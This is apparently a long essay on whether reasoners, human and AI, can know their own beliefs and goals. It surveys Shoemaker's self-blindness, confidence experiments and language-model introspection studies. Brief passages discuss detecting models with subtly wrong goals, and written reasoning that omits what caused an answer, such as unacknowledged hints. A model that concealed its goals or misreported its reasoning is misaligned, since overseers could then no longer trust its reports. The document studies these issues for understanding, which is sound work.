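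Someone still has to judge fidelity in Drexler's picture, but a testing service only has to decide whether, for example, a new translation program translates accurately and does nothing else. That is easier than deciding whether a general agent will keep its goals forever. Drexler also expects people to guide what the services build. It is harder to judge whether the whole process still serves human purposes after many rounds of improvement, and a tester that examines one product at a time might never consider this. For example, each new version of a news service might hold readers' attention slightly better and pass every separate test, while the service gradually stopped informing them.

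Dividing the work also helps distinguish skill at building AI from skill at judging it. A system can show research skill by writing a training program that runs and produces a model with a higher score. A system that had built the AI in the experiment with keys and chests would have succeeded by this measure, since the AI did well throughout training. To test whether the system could judge fidelity, an examiner would have to ask it, before anyone changed the number of keys, whether the AI had learned to value chests or keys.

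An examiner could test the parity claim directly by preparing 200 models, giving half of them a slightly wrong goal that doesn't affect their usual scores, and asking a system to pick those out. She would also give the system 200 programs, half of them with ordinary faults that experts find as hard to detect as the wrong goals. If the system correctly identified 90 per cent of the faulty programs but did no better than chance on the models' goals, its ability to judge successors would lag behind its general competence. The test needs similar numbers of good and bad models because bad successors may be rare in practice. If only one in 1,000 had the wrong goal, a system that approved every model without examining it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

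## Whether a rational human could lack knowledge of their own mind

A person who reasoned as well as anyone else about the weather, medicine and other people, but couldn't tell what she believed, would be a counterexample to the parity claim. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued from 1988 onwards that such a person is impossible. Psychologists have found that a different kind of self-knowledge, the ability to tell when one is right, can get worse while a person's performance stays the same.

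### George, who has to find out what he believes

A person can usually say whether she thinks it is raining without observing her own behaviour. Anyone else has to ask her or see whether she picks up an umbrella. Shoemaker called a person *self-blind* if he could learn about his own mind only in the way that others could, so that he would have to observe his own behaviour to find out what he believes. Parrott (2017) explains in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that a self-blind person is at least as rational as an ordinary one and understands what beliefs, desires and intentions are. Unlike Perry's shopper, he also knows which person he is.

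Shoemaker wanted to refute the theory that people have an *inner sense*, which detects their mental states much as eyes detect light. *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, a set of course notes by Byrne and Paul (2015), explains how self-blindness bears on this theory. Blind people are as intelligent and rational as anyone else, because blindness affects only a mechanism for detecting things. If people knew their own beliefs through a similar mechanism, it could also fail while their reasoning remained intact, and they would be self-blind. If self-blindness is impossible, the theory is probably wrong.

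Shoemaker's main argument is about an imaginary self-blind man named George:

1. George understands the word "believe", so he sees that it is improper to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."
2. Because he is rational, he avoids saying it.
3. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. He therefore says "I believe" whenever other people would, and nothing he says or does reveals that he is self-blind.
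5. If a self-blind man would behave exactly like everyone else, then everyone else might be self-blind too.
6. Shoemaker considers this absurd, and concludes that George can't be self-blind after all.

The sentence in step 1 is an example of *Moore's paradox*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But by sincerely saying that it is raining, the speaker shows that she believes it, and then she denies that she does.

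One objection is that George would sometimes reveal his self-blindness. Byrne and Paul imagine a self-blind person whose cat has come in soaking wet on a day when rain was forecast. He also notices that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast indicate that it is raining, but his behaviour indicates that he doesn't believe it. This might puzzle George, though it would not puzzle an ordinary person.

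Shoemaker replied that George has left out some evidence about himself, namely that he has seen the cat and the forecast. Someone with that evidence almost certainly believes it is raining, so perhaps George just can't find his umbrella. Byrne and Paul answer that having this evidence means believing the cat is wet, so George can't count having it among the facts about himself unless he already knows one of his own beliefs, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

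George could partly avoid this difficulty by remembering that he looked at the cat and read the forecast, since a neighbour could have seen him do both. But people often know things without remembering how they learned them. In those cases George would have less evidence, and step 4 looks doubtful.

### Avoiding a sentence without knowing one's beliefs

Even if George always avoids Moore's sentence, he might do so without knowing what he believes. Barnett's *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* describes an exam on which Sadie can mark each statement as true or leave it blank. She gets a small bonus for each true statement she marks and a heavy penalty for each false one. The first statement is "It will rain, but I, Sadie, don't believe that it will rain."

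Suppose Sadie is self-blind and has good evidence for both halves of the statement. She still shouldn't mark it, because marking it would be evidence that she believes it will rain, in which case the second half is false. Barnett compares this with a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to be rid of psychopaths and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is certain that only a psychopath would press the button. If he finds himself about to press it, he has reason to think it will kill him.

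Sadie can therefore think about what her mark would reveal and work out that she should leave the statement blank. She needs to know how beliefs usually influence answers, but not whether she believes that it will rain. If Barnett is right, the fact that rational people don't say such things is no evidence that rationality requires them to know their own beliefs.

Shoemaker and others hold that it is irrational even to believe Moore's sentence, because anyone who believed it would believe the first half and so make the second half false. Barnett disagrees, and gives the example of Sylvie, who consults an oracle that has always been right. It tells her that she will not at this moment come to believe any new conjunction (a statement that joins two others with "and"). Sylvie has excellent reason to believe that the oracle predicted this and that its prediction is true. But if she combines the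 two into one belief, she will believe a new conjunction and make the prediction false.

Barnett admits the case is tricky but thinks Sylvie should believe the conjunction, at least for a moment, because it follows from things she has good reason to believe. Similarly, a self-blind person with strong evidence of rain and misleading evidence about her own beliefs might rationally believe Moore's sentence. She would be wrong about herself but would have made no mistake in reasoning. The parity claim rules out this sort of reasoner, although Barnett's argument shows only that Moore's paradox doesn't rule her out.

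### Speaking as if one knew

Another objection is that George might talk as we do and still not know what he believes. What Shoemaker called the "zany argument" could lead George from a fact about the weather to a statement about himself. If it is raining, it is useful for anyone to act accordingly, which includes telling other people that one believes it is raining so that they can help. George should therefore say "I believe that it is raining."

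*Reasoning and Self-Knowledge* (Fricke 2018) points out that this gives George a reason to *say* that he believes it is raining, but no reason to think that he does. He could use the words like a password, without taking them to describe anything. Fricke also doubts that acting on a claim always involves acting as if one believes it. A hospital may isolate a patient in case she has Ebola while her doctors make clear that they don't believe she has it.

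Shoemaker thought the argument showed that ordinary intelligence and beliefs are enough to explain the behaviour we take as evidence of self-knowledge. He did not claim that people reason this way whenever they say what they believe. Barnett reports that Shoemaker also answered the charge that he was confusing behaviour with knowledge. If self-knowledge made no difference to what people do, he argued, it could not have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, and nobody could explain why we have a special faculty for it.

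This answer overlooks the possibility that people have two ways of knowing their own minds. Byrne and Paul compare George to someone with red-green colour blindness, who uses other cues to apply words like "red" and "green". Colour-blind people do this so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798, but their success doesn't show that other people lack colour vision. George's reasoning might likewise be a backup for an inner sense that most people have. The inner sense could still have been worth having if it was faster or worked when other cues were missing.

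Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Self-knowledge is knowing what one believes, however one found out, while introspective awareness is a way of finding out that nobody else can use. George lacks introspective awareness by definition, but he may still have self-knowledge, because he can use the evidence about himself that other people have. Kind thinks that Shoemaker ignores some of this evidence and that it accounts for what he says about Moore's paradox. An MIT seminar handout (2015) makes the similar point that George's success might show that ordinary self-knowledge needs no privileged method.

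Kind's distinction weakens Shoemaker's case against inner sense but doesn't weaken the parity claim, which is about how well a reasoner knows itself, not how it gets that knowledge. If George can learn what he believes by applying his general intelligence to evidence about himself, his case supports the claim. He would be a counterexample only if his method left him knowing less about his beliefs than people ordinarily know about theirs. That seems likely for beliefs he has never acted on, since they have left no traces for him to observe.

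In *Self-Blindness?* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote that he knew of no clear clinical case of someone who, like George, could learn their own beliefs only by noticing how they behaved. He suspected that the lack of cases has different explanations for pain and for belief.

He could imagine a person who felt pain, flinched and said "ow!", but could only find out that she was in pain by observing this behaviour. He thought her brain would probably soon detect the regularities and develop a shortcut, perhaps basing the judgement "I am in pain" on the impulse to say "ow!", even when she kept quiet. The shortcut might then amount to introspection. This suggests that a reasoner able to learn about its own internal signals may acquire self-knowledge that nobody built in. This inference doesn't apply to a system whose designers have kept those signals out of its model of the world,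 as Byrnes proposed for his oracle.

On belief, Schwitzgebel was closer to Shoemaker. He thinks that believing something is being prone to act and react in certain ways, including saying that one believes it without first observing oneself. Someone who had the concept of belief but could never do this would be defective as a believer. On this view, no real person is like George partly because of what "belief" means, so the absence of such people tells us less about which abilities must occur together.

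### Changing one's mind

Shoemaker's other main argument is that people couldn't revise their beliefs rationally unless they knew what their beliefs were. Suppose a woman believes that today is Monday and that the museum is closed on Mondays. She then walks past and sees visitors going in. The argument continues as follows:

1. She sees that three statements can't all be true: today is Monday, the museum is closed on Mondays, and the museum is open today.
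2. Three inconsistent statements are not a problem in themselves. If she had read them in a novel, she would have no reason to change her mind about anything.
3. They are a problem for her only because she believes them or has reason to.
4. To see that she has a problem, she must therefore know that she believes them, or at least that she has reason to.
5. Rational people do notice such problems and deal with them, so rational people must know what they believe.

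*A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) describes a related argument. When it isn't obvious how new evidence should change a person's beliefs, she has to decide which arguments to examine. An argument that the museum is open on Mondays matters to her if she believes that it isn't, so choosing which arguments to examine seems to require knowing what she believes.

One reply is that people often revise their beliefs automatically. Fricke gives the example of someone who plans a walk, notices it has started to hail, and stays at home. Someone else expects to find a key in a drawer, opens it, finds no key, and drops the belief. Neither person needs to think "I believed something false". A dog that hears its food bag rustle and then gets no food can also change its expectations, although few people would say it knows what it believes.

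Shoemaker accepted that some revision is automatic. He had in mind cases in which someone has to investigate, by collecting data or running experiments, to find out which belief is wrong. Fricke doubts that even these require self-knowledge. The woman outside the museum has good reasons to think that it is Monday, that the museum is closed on Mondays and that the museum is open today. If she notices these reasons and sees that the three statements conflict, she knows that something is wrong. She can then ask whether it is really Monday, which is a question about the day rather than about herself, and look at a newspaper.

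Fricke also finds a gap between steps 3 and 4. Even if something is a problem only under a certain condition, a person can recognise the problem without knowing that the condition holds. A figure is a circle only if all its points are the same distance from the centre, but a child can recognise a circle by comparing it with another one, without knowing anything about distances. Similarly, the woman may need to have the beliefs to have a problem, but she may not need to know that she has them to notice the problem.

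Shoemaker thought that this picture left out the person who does the thinking. Without self-knowledge, he argued, deliberation would be a battle between beliefs that merely takes place inside someone. Fricke finds the picture less strange than Shoemaker did. People choose what to pay attention to, but they don't choose when an insight changes their minds, and having an insight is more like seeing something than doing something.

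Fricke's examples show that a reasoner can correct many errors by looking at the world again, but some corrections require information about the reasoner. If the woman learns that she has misread her calendar on four of the last ten mornings, she should become less confident that it is Monday. She can make this correction only if she knows that her belief came from her own reading of the calendar. Similarly, Byrnes's oracle could correct its estimates only if it knew they were its own.

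Fricke therefore makes a good case that general reasoning can work without the thought "I believe this". If so, a reasoner could be competent with little self-description. His argument is less successful for self-trust, because a reasoner has to connect its track record with its own conclusions before it can use that record to judge them.

### Whether rationality does the work

Like Shoemaker, Parrott thinks self-blindness is probably impossible, mainly because he finds a truly self-blind person very hard to imagine. He then assumes for the sake of argument that it is impossible and asks why. Shoemaker's answer was that a belief and a person's knowledge of it are not wholly separate. Trees can exist in a world where nobody can see them, because a tree is separate from anyone's perception of it. Shoemaker thought that if beliefs were separate from our knowledge of them in the same way, a rational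 person could have beliefs without any direct access to them.

Parrott replies that two separate things can always occur together in a particular kind of creature because of that creature's nature. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* gives a similar example. Every human who is short-lived by our standards must die before the age of 120, but this follows from what "short-lived" means, not from what it is to be human. Likewise, if everyone who has beliefs and the concept of belief must have access to those beliefs, the explanation may lie in the concept, though Parrott thinks it lies in rationality.

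He supports this with an example about a man who learns from his own behaviour that he thinks his neighbourhood is unsafe. The man notices that he keeps checking the locks, walks home very fast and looks over his shoulder. This behaviour is good evidence that he believes the neighbourhood is unsafe, but it is not evidence that it *is* unsafe. If he learned about all his beliefs this way, he could always find that he believed something he saw no reason to believe.

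According to Parrott, a rational person can't always relate to her beliefs as an observer. When she decides that there is no good reason to believe something, she normally stops believing it at once, without first discovering the belief and then trying to change it. From her own point of view, her beliefs depend on her reasons for them, so she must be able to know them without relying on observing herself.

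A rational person can still make mistakes about particular beliefs. Suppose a man believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. Crime then falls over several years, and he would now say "No" if asked whether it was unsafe, but he may keep fitting extra locks and looking over his shoulder. Parrott describes him as still having the old belief, which has become irrational. The man is a rational person with a normal capacity to know his own beliefs, yet he is unaware of one that affects how he behaves every evening.

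Parrott's explanation fits the parity claim better than Shoemaker's because it derives knowledge of one's beliefs from being rational in general. But a rational person, in his sense, takes responsibility for her beliefs and gives up those she can't support, as well as being good at reaching true conclusions. A machine might produce excellent forecasts without treating its conclusions this way, and his argument would not apply to it.

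### From "it will rain" to "I believe it will rain"

None of this explains how a rational person finds out what she believes. The philosopher Alex Byrne proposed a method that requires no inner sense and almost no reasoning. He took the idea from Gareth Evans, who observed that a person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" thinks about armies and treaties rather than her own mind, just as she would if asked "Will there be a third world war?"

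Byrne turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Here p stands for any statement. Suppose a woman looks at dark clouds and concludes that it will rain. By following the rule, she also concludes "I believe that it will rain."

Someone who reasons from "it will rain" to "I believe it will rain" will be right about her own belief, though the inference looks terrible because most facts about the weather are not evidence that anyone believes them. She can't make the inference until she has concluded that it will rain, and by then she believes it. Her conclusion about herself is true even if the day stays dry.

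Fricke compares the rule with two others that look much like it.

| Rule | If she is right that it will rain | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If p, believe that you believe that p | True | True |
| If p, believe that you know that p | True | False |
| If p, believe that Fred believes that p | Depends on Fred | Depends on Fred |

The rule about Fred shows why the method gives her special access to her own mind. She forms her conclusions from her own beliefs, not Fred's, so she needs other evidence to find out what he thinks.

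Using Byrne's method, she could describe every one of her beliefs correctly without having any idea how far to trust them. Suppose she draws 100 conclusions about the weather and 60 are true. If she applies Byrne's rule to all of them, she will be right about what she believes every time, but if she applies the rule about knowledge, she will wrongly claim to know the 40 that are false, and she can't use the rule to identify them.

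The philosopher Matthew Boyle objects that the inference from "it will rain" to "I believe that it will rain" is "mad". He argues that a thoughtful person who asked herself why she thinks she has this belief would see that "because it will rain" is no answer, and would have to give up her claim to have it. Fricke replies that people don't always abandon a belief when they can't show that it is true. He adds that a thoughtful person can also understand why the inference works. She normally believes whatever she finds to be true, so when she finds that it will rain, she can conclude that she believes it.

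Brie Gertler raised a different objection, that the rule may create beliefs instead of finding them. Someone may be asked whether she believes that Lima is further south than Nairobi when she has never thought about it. She pictures a map, decides that it is, and truthfully answers "Yes", although she had no such belief a minute earlier. Fricke answers that people need not start with a question. The rule could be a tendency to go from a belief one already has to the thought that one has it. But he accepts that the rule can never reveal that one has *no* belief on a subject, and that people must have another way of knowing this.

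That is a serious gap for a reasoner that has to decide when to look for more information, because it needs to notice where it has no opinion. Still, Byrne's rule is the clearest account of how general reasoning could produce some self-description with little extra machinery. If people know their beliefs through ordinary reasoning and a simple rule, nobody should lose this knowledge while the rest of their thinking remains normal. This prediction agrees with the lack of clinical cases.

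### Being right and knowing when one is right

Experiments on confidence test whether people can tell their good answers from their bad ones, which Byrne's rule leaves out. In a typical experiment, someone briefly sees two circles, says which contains more dots, and then says how sure she is. Researchers can measure both how often she is right and her insight, meaning how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

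The following invented results show how two people can perform equally well but differ in insight.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| "Sure" when right | 56 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| "Sure" when wrong | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| "Sure" in total | 60 | 60 |

Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and say "sure" 60 times. Anna is sure of 70 per cent of her right answers and 20 per cent of her wrong ones, while Ben is sure of 60 per cent of each. If they handed their doubtful answers to someone else to check, Anna would pass on 16 of her 20 mistakes and Ben would pass on eight of his.

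Good calibration doesn't guarantee insight either. If Ben gave every answer a confidence of 80 per cent, he would be perfectly calibrated, since 80 per cent of his answers are right, but he still couldn't tell which ones were wrong. People also usually find it easier to recognise their mistakes on easy tasks, so researchers often adjust the difficulty until everyone is about equally accurate, or compare a person's insight with the level they would expect from her accuracy.

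The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and colleagues used this approach in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014). They compared seven patients who had damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with 11 patients who had damage to the temporal lobe, at the side, and 19 healthy people. Everyone did a visual task and a memory task and rated their confidence in their answers.

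The three groups were about equally accurate, but on the visual task, the confidence of the patients with prefrontal damage was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. On the memory task, their insight was normal. The study included only seven of these patients, so it can't show how common or how large such a deficit is. None of them had lost all insight, and they were not self-blind in Shoemaker's sense, since they could say what they believed about the circles. But the result is evidence against a strong version of the parity claim, that equal competence at a task always brings equal competence at judging one's own performance.

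The study also suggests that insight may not be a single ability. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), however, Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 people on four tasks involving different kinds of memory, perception and mental control, and found that people with better insight on one task tended to have better insight on others. Both findings can be true if insight depends partly on something all the tasks share and partly on something specific to each. Damage could then impair one kind of insight and spare another, even though the two are usually correlated in healthy people.

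A correlation between different kinds of insight does not establish a correlation between insight and general reasoning, which matters for the parity claim. People who are good at spotting their own mistakes in memory tasks may also be good at spotting them in perception tasks without performing better than average at either kind of task.

### Explaining one's own choices

People can also be wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, no shopper mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost all the shoppers said no.

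Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by relying on common ideas about what influences choices, instead of observing their own minds. Their evidence was that people's explanations often match the guesses of outsiders who are told about the situation. If so, a woman who explains why she chose a pair of stockings may, like George, be reasoning about herself as she would about anyone else.

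Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller doubted in 1978 that the shoppers had made such a clear mistake, because the researchers had found the effect by comparing many people, which no individual shopper could do. If position raised the number of shoppers who chose the last pair from 25 in 100 to 40 in 100, 25 of those 40 might have chosen it anyway, and they would be right to deny that position made a difference. The other 15 would be wrong, but none of them could have seen the pattern in the whole group.

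Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers might have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before. Their way of comparing quality would then have led them to the last pair, and "I chose it for its quality" would be a fair report of their thinking. The experiment therefore shows that a sincere and plausible explanation can omit something that influenced a choice, and that the person giving it may not notice the omission, but it doesn't show that people have no access to their own reasoning.

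Explaining a choice and knowing what one believes are both forms of self-description, but explaining a choice is considerably harder. Byrne's rule takes a person from a conclusion to the fact that she holds it, not to what caused her to hold it. Shoemaker's and Parrott's arguments are also mainly about knowing what one believes. A reasoner could satisfy all three philosophers' accounts and still be unable to say which considerations led to its answers. The confidence experiments are about self-prediction, since a confidence rating is a forecast of whether an answer will turn out to be right. They are also about the evidence a person needs for self-trust.

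Nobody in these experiments had to judge a successor. But people who explain their own choices wrongly could face the problem Salib describes, in which a maker that doesn't know its own goals can't check whether a successor shares them.

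## How well language models know themselves

Language models are now close to being a second kind of general-purpose reasoner, alongside humans. They are programs that learn to predict text from an enormous number of examples, and the best ones write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers can compare models of different ability and measure each model's knowledge of itself separately from its other knowledge. They can also record and alter the activity inside a model far more precisely than in a human brain.

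### Separating self-knowledge from hearsay

A model can describe itself correctly by repeating what people have written about AI. If a user asks whether it makes mistakes multiplying large numbers, it may answer "yes" because many articles report that language models do. It might give the same answer even if its developers had quietly fixed the problem.

Researchers ask whether a model predicts itself better than another model does with the same evidence. Suppose model A correctly predicts 70 of 100 of its own answers, while model B, after studying thousands of A's past answers, correctly predicts only 50 of the same 100. A seems to have a source of information about itself that B lacks. Researchers call this *privileged access*. If B also gets 70 right, A may be relying on the same evidence as B.

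The parity claim doesn't require privileged access, because outside evidence may be enough, as with Shoemaker's George. But there is little outside evidence about a model that is new or has just changed. A model that relied only on outside evidence would know least about itself right after modifying itself, which is when it would most need to check the result.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by asking models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second letter of its answer will be "u". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning first.

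At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then *fine-tuned* (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned other models on the same kind of examples to predict the first model's behaviour, and tested all of them on new sets of questions.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Correct predictions by the model itself | Correct predictions by the other model |
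|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's answers less well than Llama did. In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without asking it about the change. GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers then matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent.

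Binder and colleagues suspect that a model does this by internally working out what it would say and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be favourable, any better than by guessing the most common answer. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

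A model might predict its own behavior better than an unrelated model can without having any inside information. If its predictions fit a very similar model just as well, it may only know the tendencies the two share. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with very similar ones, such as two models of the same design that started training from different random numbers.

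The researchers tested 21 openly available models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce, and separately asked the model which was better English. Models usually preferred the grammatical sentence on both measures, but agreement between the measures was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Once the researchers allowed for how similar two models were, a model's stated judgements matched its own tendencies no better than they matched those of a very similar model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, also found no sign that models had privileged access to their own tendencies.

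This is good evidence that asking a model about grammar doesn't reveal which sentences it tends to produce. It is weaker evidence about self-prediction, because the questions were about English, not the model. A person who says "ain't" every day can truthfully say that "isn't" is better English.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a strict definition of introspection. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. A person who reads her temperature from a thermometer learns something true about herself, but this isn't introspection because anyone else could have read it too.

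They applied this to a setting also called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or a video-game creature, then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and no better than by guessing. This was a hard test, however, because the setting takes effect after the model has calculated how likely each word is. The model may have no evidence of its temperature except the words it has already written.

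More recent work has found some self-prediction without fine-tuning. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models, for example, to predict the fourth or seventh word of their own answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. However, unlike the study of grammar, this comparison didn't control for similarity between models.

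Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT 5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made without reasoning were. They take this as evidence that the model has access to its later decisions. But in a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma. Asking GPT 5.2 for a prediction may therefore have made it consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to its eventual choice without any self-knowledge.

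### Describing habits acquired in training

A model could also know about a lasting habit, such as a tendency to take risks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways. A model they trained to write insecure software could then describe its work with the sentence "The code I write is insecure".

In the same year, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. To take an invented example, a model might learn to choose flats by giving ceiling height four times as much weight as rent. No article about AI would reveal such a preference, and common sense would suggest the opposite. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that the models described these weights accurately and that the experiment had strong controls against guessing from the question.

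Plunkett's team pointed out that such a report may come from stored knowledge instead of observation of the decision as it happens. For example, a man may say he is impatient because he has long known it, without noticing his impatience at that moment. A report from stored knowledge is still a self-description, and the system in Salib's paper-clip example lacked that kind of self-description when it couldn't check whether its successor shared its goals. But a model can report how heavily it weighs a few factors in a simple choice much more easily than it can report everything it would pursue in situations it has never faced.

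### Detecting a planted concept

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when their activations are changed. To find the activation pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in its activations, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

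A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Sometimes the concept influenced the model's answer, but the model didn't recognise it. After Lindsey planted "ocean", for example, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

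A success rate of 20 per cent would mean little if the model often reported thoughts that weren't there. In 100 trials with nothing planted, the publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms, and so did *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. No base model named planted concepts more often than it gave false alarms.

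Lindsey also checked whether planting a concept merely made the model more likely to say "yes". It didn't when he asked unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no". The model's ability to recognise the concept depended on being told what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two out of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

The main criticism is that the model may detect that something is odd without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B gave results like Claude's on the original test, with very few false alarms, but they also often classified the new trials as planted thoughts. When given a separate answer for manipulation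 through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

The same researchers found a related problem in another test, in which models learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple programs given only the words of the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

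Singh and colleagues could not repeat the planted-thought test on Opus 4.1, because outsiders can't alter its activations. They conclude only that the evidence doesn't establish that models monitor their own states, not that models can't. Opus 4.1 named concepts correctly, but that doesn't establish self-monitoring either. Once a model has noticed something odd and begun to describe it, the planted pattern may push it towards the right word.

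The robot described earlier, which kept returning to rooms where radiation corrupted its memory, would still do better if it could tell that something was wrong with its processing, even if it couldn't tell what. But if it noticed only 20 per cent of the time, even with advance warning, it would miss most of the damage.

### How much of its activity a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from July 2026, examines which parts of a model's internal activity the model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely, on average across 1,000 texts, to produce that word immediately or later. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

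In one experiment, researchers asked a language model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, its internal pattern for "soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then divided the model's representation of various concepts into two parts. One consisted of these word patterns and accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance, and the other accounted for the rest. Swapping the smaller part for the equivalent part of another concept moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. A swap of the same size in the larger part did so in 5 per cent.

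The model also uses some information that enters the reportable part only when a question calls for it. When the researchers asked it to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it chose "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear among the active patterns. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear, and the model answered correctly.

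People can't report most of what their brains do either, so these results don't show that models are worse than people at knowing themselves. The method also selects patterns by their effect on what the model says, so some link with verbal report was inevitable. It is still surprising that so much depends on such a small part. The researchers add that their method covers only concepts with a single-word name (more exactly, a single item in the model's vocabulary), so it may miss other things the model can report.

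### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They showed models several multiple-choice questions with answers, in which the correct answer always came first, and then asked a new question. The models tended to choose the first answer. When asked why, the models generally gave reasons related to the question's subject and didn't mention the answer's position.

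Suppose a model reads five examples in which the correct answer is always listed first, and then a question about which of two metals melts at a lower temperature, with the wrong metal listed first. It picks the wrong metal and explains that softer metals melt more easily. If it picks the right metal when the answers in the examples are shuffled, then the pattern led to the wrong answer, but the model didn't mention the pattern in its explanation.

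The shoppers who chose stockings by position similarly left position out of their explanations, but the models were shown the whole pattern. Smith and Miller's objection still applies to single answers, and only the comparison with shuffled examples shows when position made no difference.

The models Turpin tested are now old, but newer models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar weakness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers hid hints to the answer in the question, these models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations internally. A model may therefore argue well for an answer without accurately describing how it found that answer.

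### Forecasting success before starting

A system deciding whether to attempt a task needs to forecast whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual one.

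Most models could still predict to some extent which tasks they would solve. When a task the model solved was compared with one it failed, most models had given the solved task a higher probability of success more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one after another. It could decline an offer, or accept it and earn a dollar for success or lose a dollar for failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of completing. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. A model that put its chance of success at 80 per cent would expect to earn 60 cents from a task whose true average return was zero.

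The models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out, but not all of them learned from this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to turn down about half the offers and made more money, mainly because it became more cautious rather than better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions and made almost nothing. All the models made roughly rational choices given their forecasts, so their bad results came from bad forecasts. An agent that made such forecasts would make the kind of error that the estimation argument assumes does not occur.

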